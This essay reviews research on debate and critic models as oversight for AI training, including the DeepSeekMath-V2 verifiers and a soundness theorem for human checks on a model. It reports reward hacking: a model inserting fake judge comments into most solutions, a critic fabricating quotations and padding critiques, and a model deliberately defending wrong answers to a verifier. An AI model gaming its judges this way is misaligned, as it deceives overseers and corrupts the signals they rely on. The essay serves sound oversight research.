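A judge that works well in a test may fail once training rewards another model for convincing it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with competition-style math problems. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice, who wrote solutions, and Bob, who criticized them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights stayed frozen, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was the share against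 her.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers used directly | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Bob made a larger difference as training continued. Without him, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice stayed accurate. The judge's longer reliability matters because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

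But Bob could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They describe parallel work by Wells and others in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

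When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and her solutions more accurate. Later statements can therefore help when a critic has learned to bluff, although they added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to recognize wrong solutions but was slow to get better at convincing the judge of the truth. Debate theory assumes that the judge can easily check a step once the opponent has pointed to it. Here, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, which might require solving the problem again even after Bob had found a real flaw.

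The researchers also trained Alice without Bob, with solutions divided into short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. The judge still read the whole solution, so the experiment tested the format, not random or step-by-step audits.

### Criticizing the critic

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of mathematical proofs and a second critic that checked the first one's objections. The training rewards both critics for agreeing with expert scores, and neither has an opponent, although Li and colleagues call the method debate-like.

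The first critic, called the verifier, lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first its reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's, so a verifier that gave a fundamentally flawed proof 0 could earn the full reward even if none of the problems it listed were real.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, which judges whether the problems the verifier lists exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so they could be high even when both models overlook an error.

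The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment's score for 24%. If a proof deserved 0, the model received nothing for claiming that it was perfect, but 0.24 for a fully accurate account of its flaws. The researchers added the self-assessment because the untrained model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

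The two critics eventually replaced human graders. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and a majority vote of meta-verifications decided whether each reported problem was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, it received a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process produced all the new labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgments.

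Experts judged that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The results show that criticism of criticism can support training on long arguments. Shao and colleagues also found that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, as debate theory assumes.

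For the hardest problems, the model kept revising a proof until it passed 64 separate checks. If the checks are independent, passing all 64 shows with 95% confidence that the same checker would reject the proof in less than 5% of further checks. Passing gives no evidence about flaws that the checker never recognizes.

### Why high accuracy is not soundness

Soundness limits how often any possible prover can get a false claim accepted, but an experiment tests only some provers. A judge that accepts 5% of false arguments in a test may accept far more from a model trained to find false arguments that the judge accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, on grade-school math problems, models trained with reinforcement learning easily exploited language models that judged answers without special training.

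The tasks also make errors relatively easy to demonstrate. For example, a critic can expose a buggy program with a single input on which it fails. The experiments with code, puzzles and competition problems did not deliberately include obfuscated arguments like those in OpenAI's human debates, so good results don't show that debate can handle obfuscation. Researchers could test this by multiplying two large secret primes and having one model argue that the product is prime.

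### What a justified bound would require

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers a soundness theorem for a person who questions a single model, whatever strategy the model uses. Two numbers have to be known before each check. The first, *q*, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is a lower limit on the probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

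*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the product of the *q̄* values for the passed checks is at most *δ*. The theorem guarantees that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*, even if the model adapts its answers and the person chooses questions as the conversation develops.

For some tasks, *q* can be calculated mathematically. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements and the organizer checks one at random each time. If the schedule violates at least one, *q* is 0.99. With *c* = 0.9 and *δ* = 5%, the organizer needs 332 passed checks. Checking all 100 requirements twice would be better, because it takes only 200 checks and misses a violation at most 1% of the time. Random checking also gives a good schedule little protection from rejection, because any mistake by the organizer could lead to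 it and the guaranteed chance of completing 332 checks without a mistake is practically zero.

Random checks are far more useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error. To check whether two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, multiply to give a third, *C*, a reviewer can pick a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. In the paper's example, the reviewer carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time. With five checks, the reviewer accepts a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the tables directly would be an exact check, but the example assumes people do this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong answer could pass 6.2% of the time.

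The reliability figures in both examples are assumptions. An average success rate from a study of reviewers would not justify *c*, because the limit must hold for every answer the model could give, including accurate answers that it deliberately makes hard to check. The theorem's guarantee for true claims also depends on an assumed lower limit on how often an honest model answers adequately.

The paper's simulations replaced the person with a language model and did not use the theorem's checks or acceptance rule. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions against Claude Haiku 4.5, the verifier. Haiku accepted 12 of them (6.1%), or 18 (9.1%) when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defense. These rates describe two ways of lying, and the paper does not treat them as estimates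 of *q*.

Sonnet's unintended errors were harder for Haiku to catch. In ordinary runs on the same science questions, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers without a revision (14.9%), although the questions Sonnet got wrong were probably harder on average. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a more difficult test, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, did better on the same questions, accepting 73% of the right answers, but it also accepted 37% of the wrong ones. No people took part in these simulations, so the reliability of human checkers remains unmeasured.
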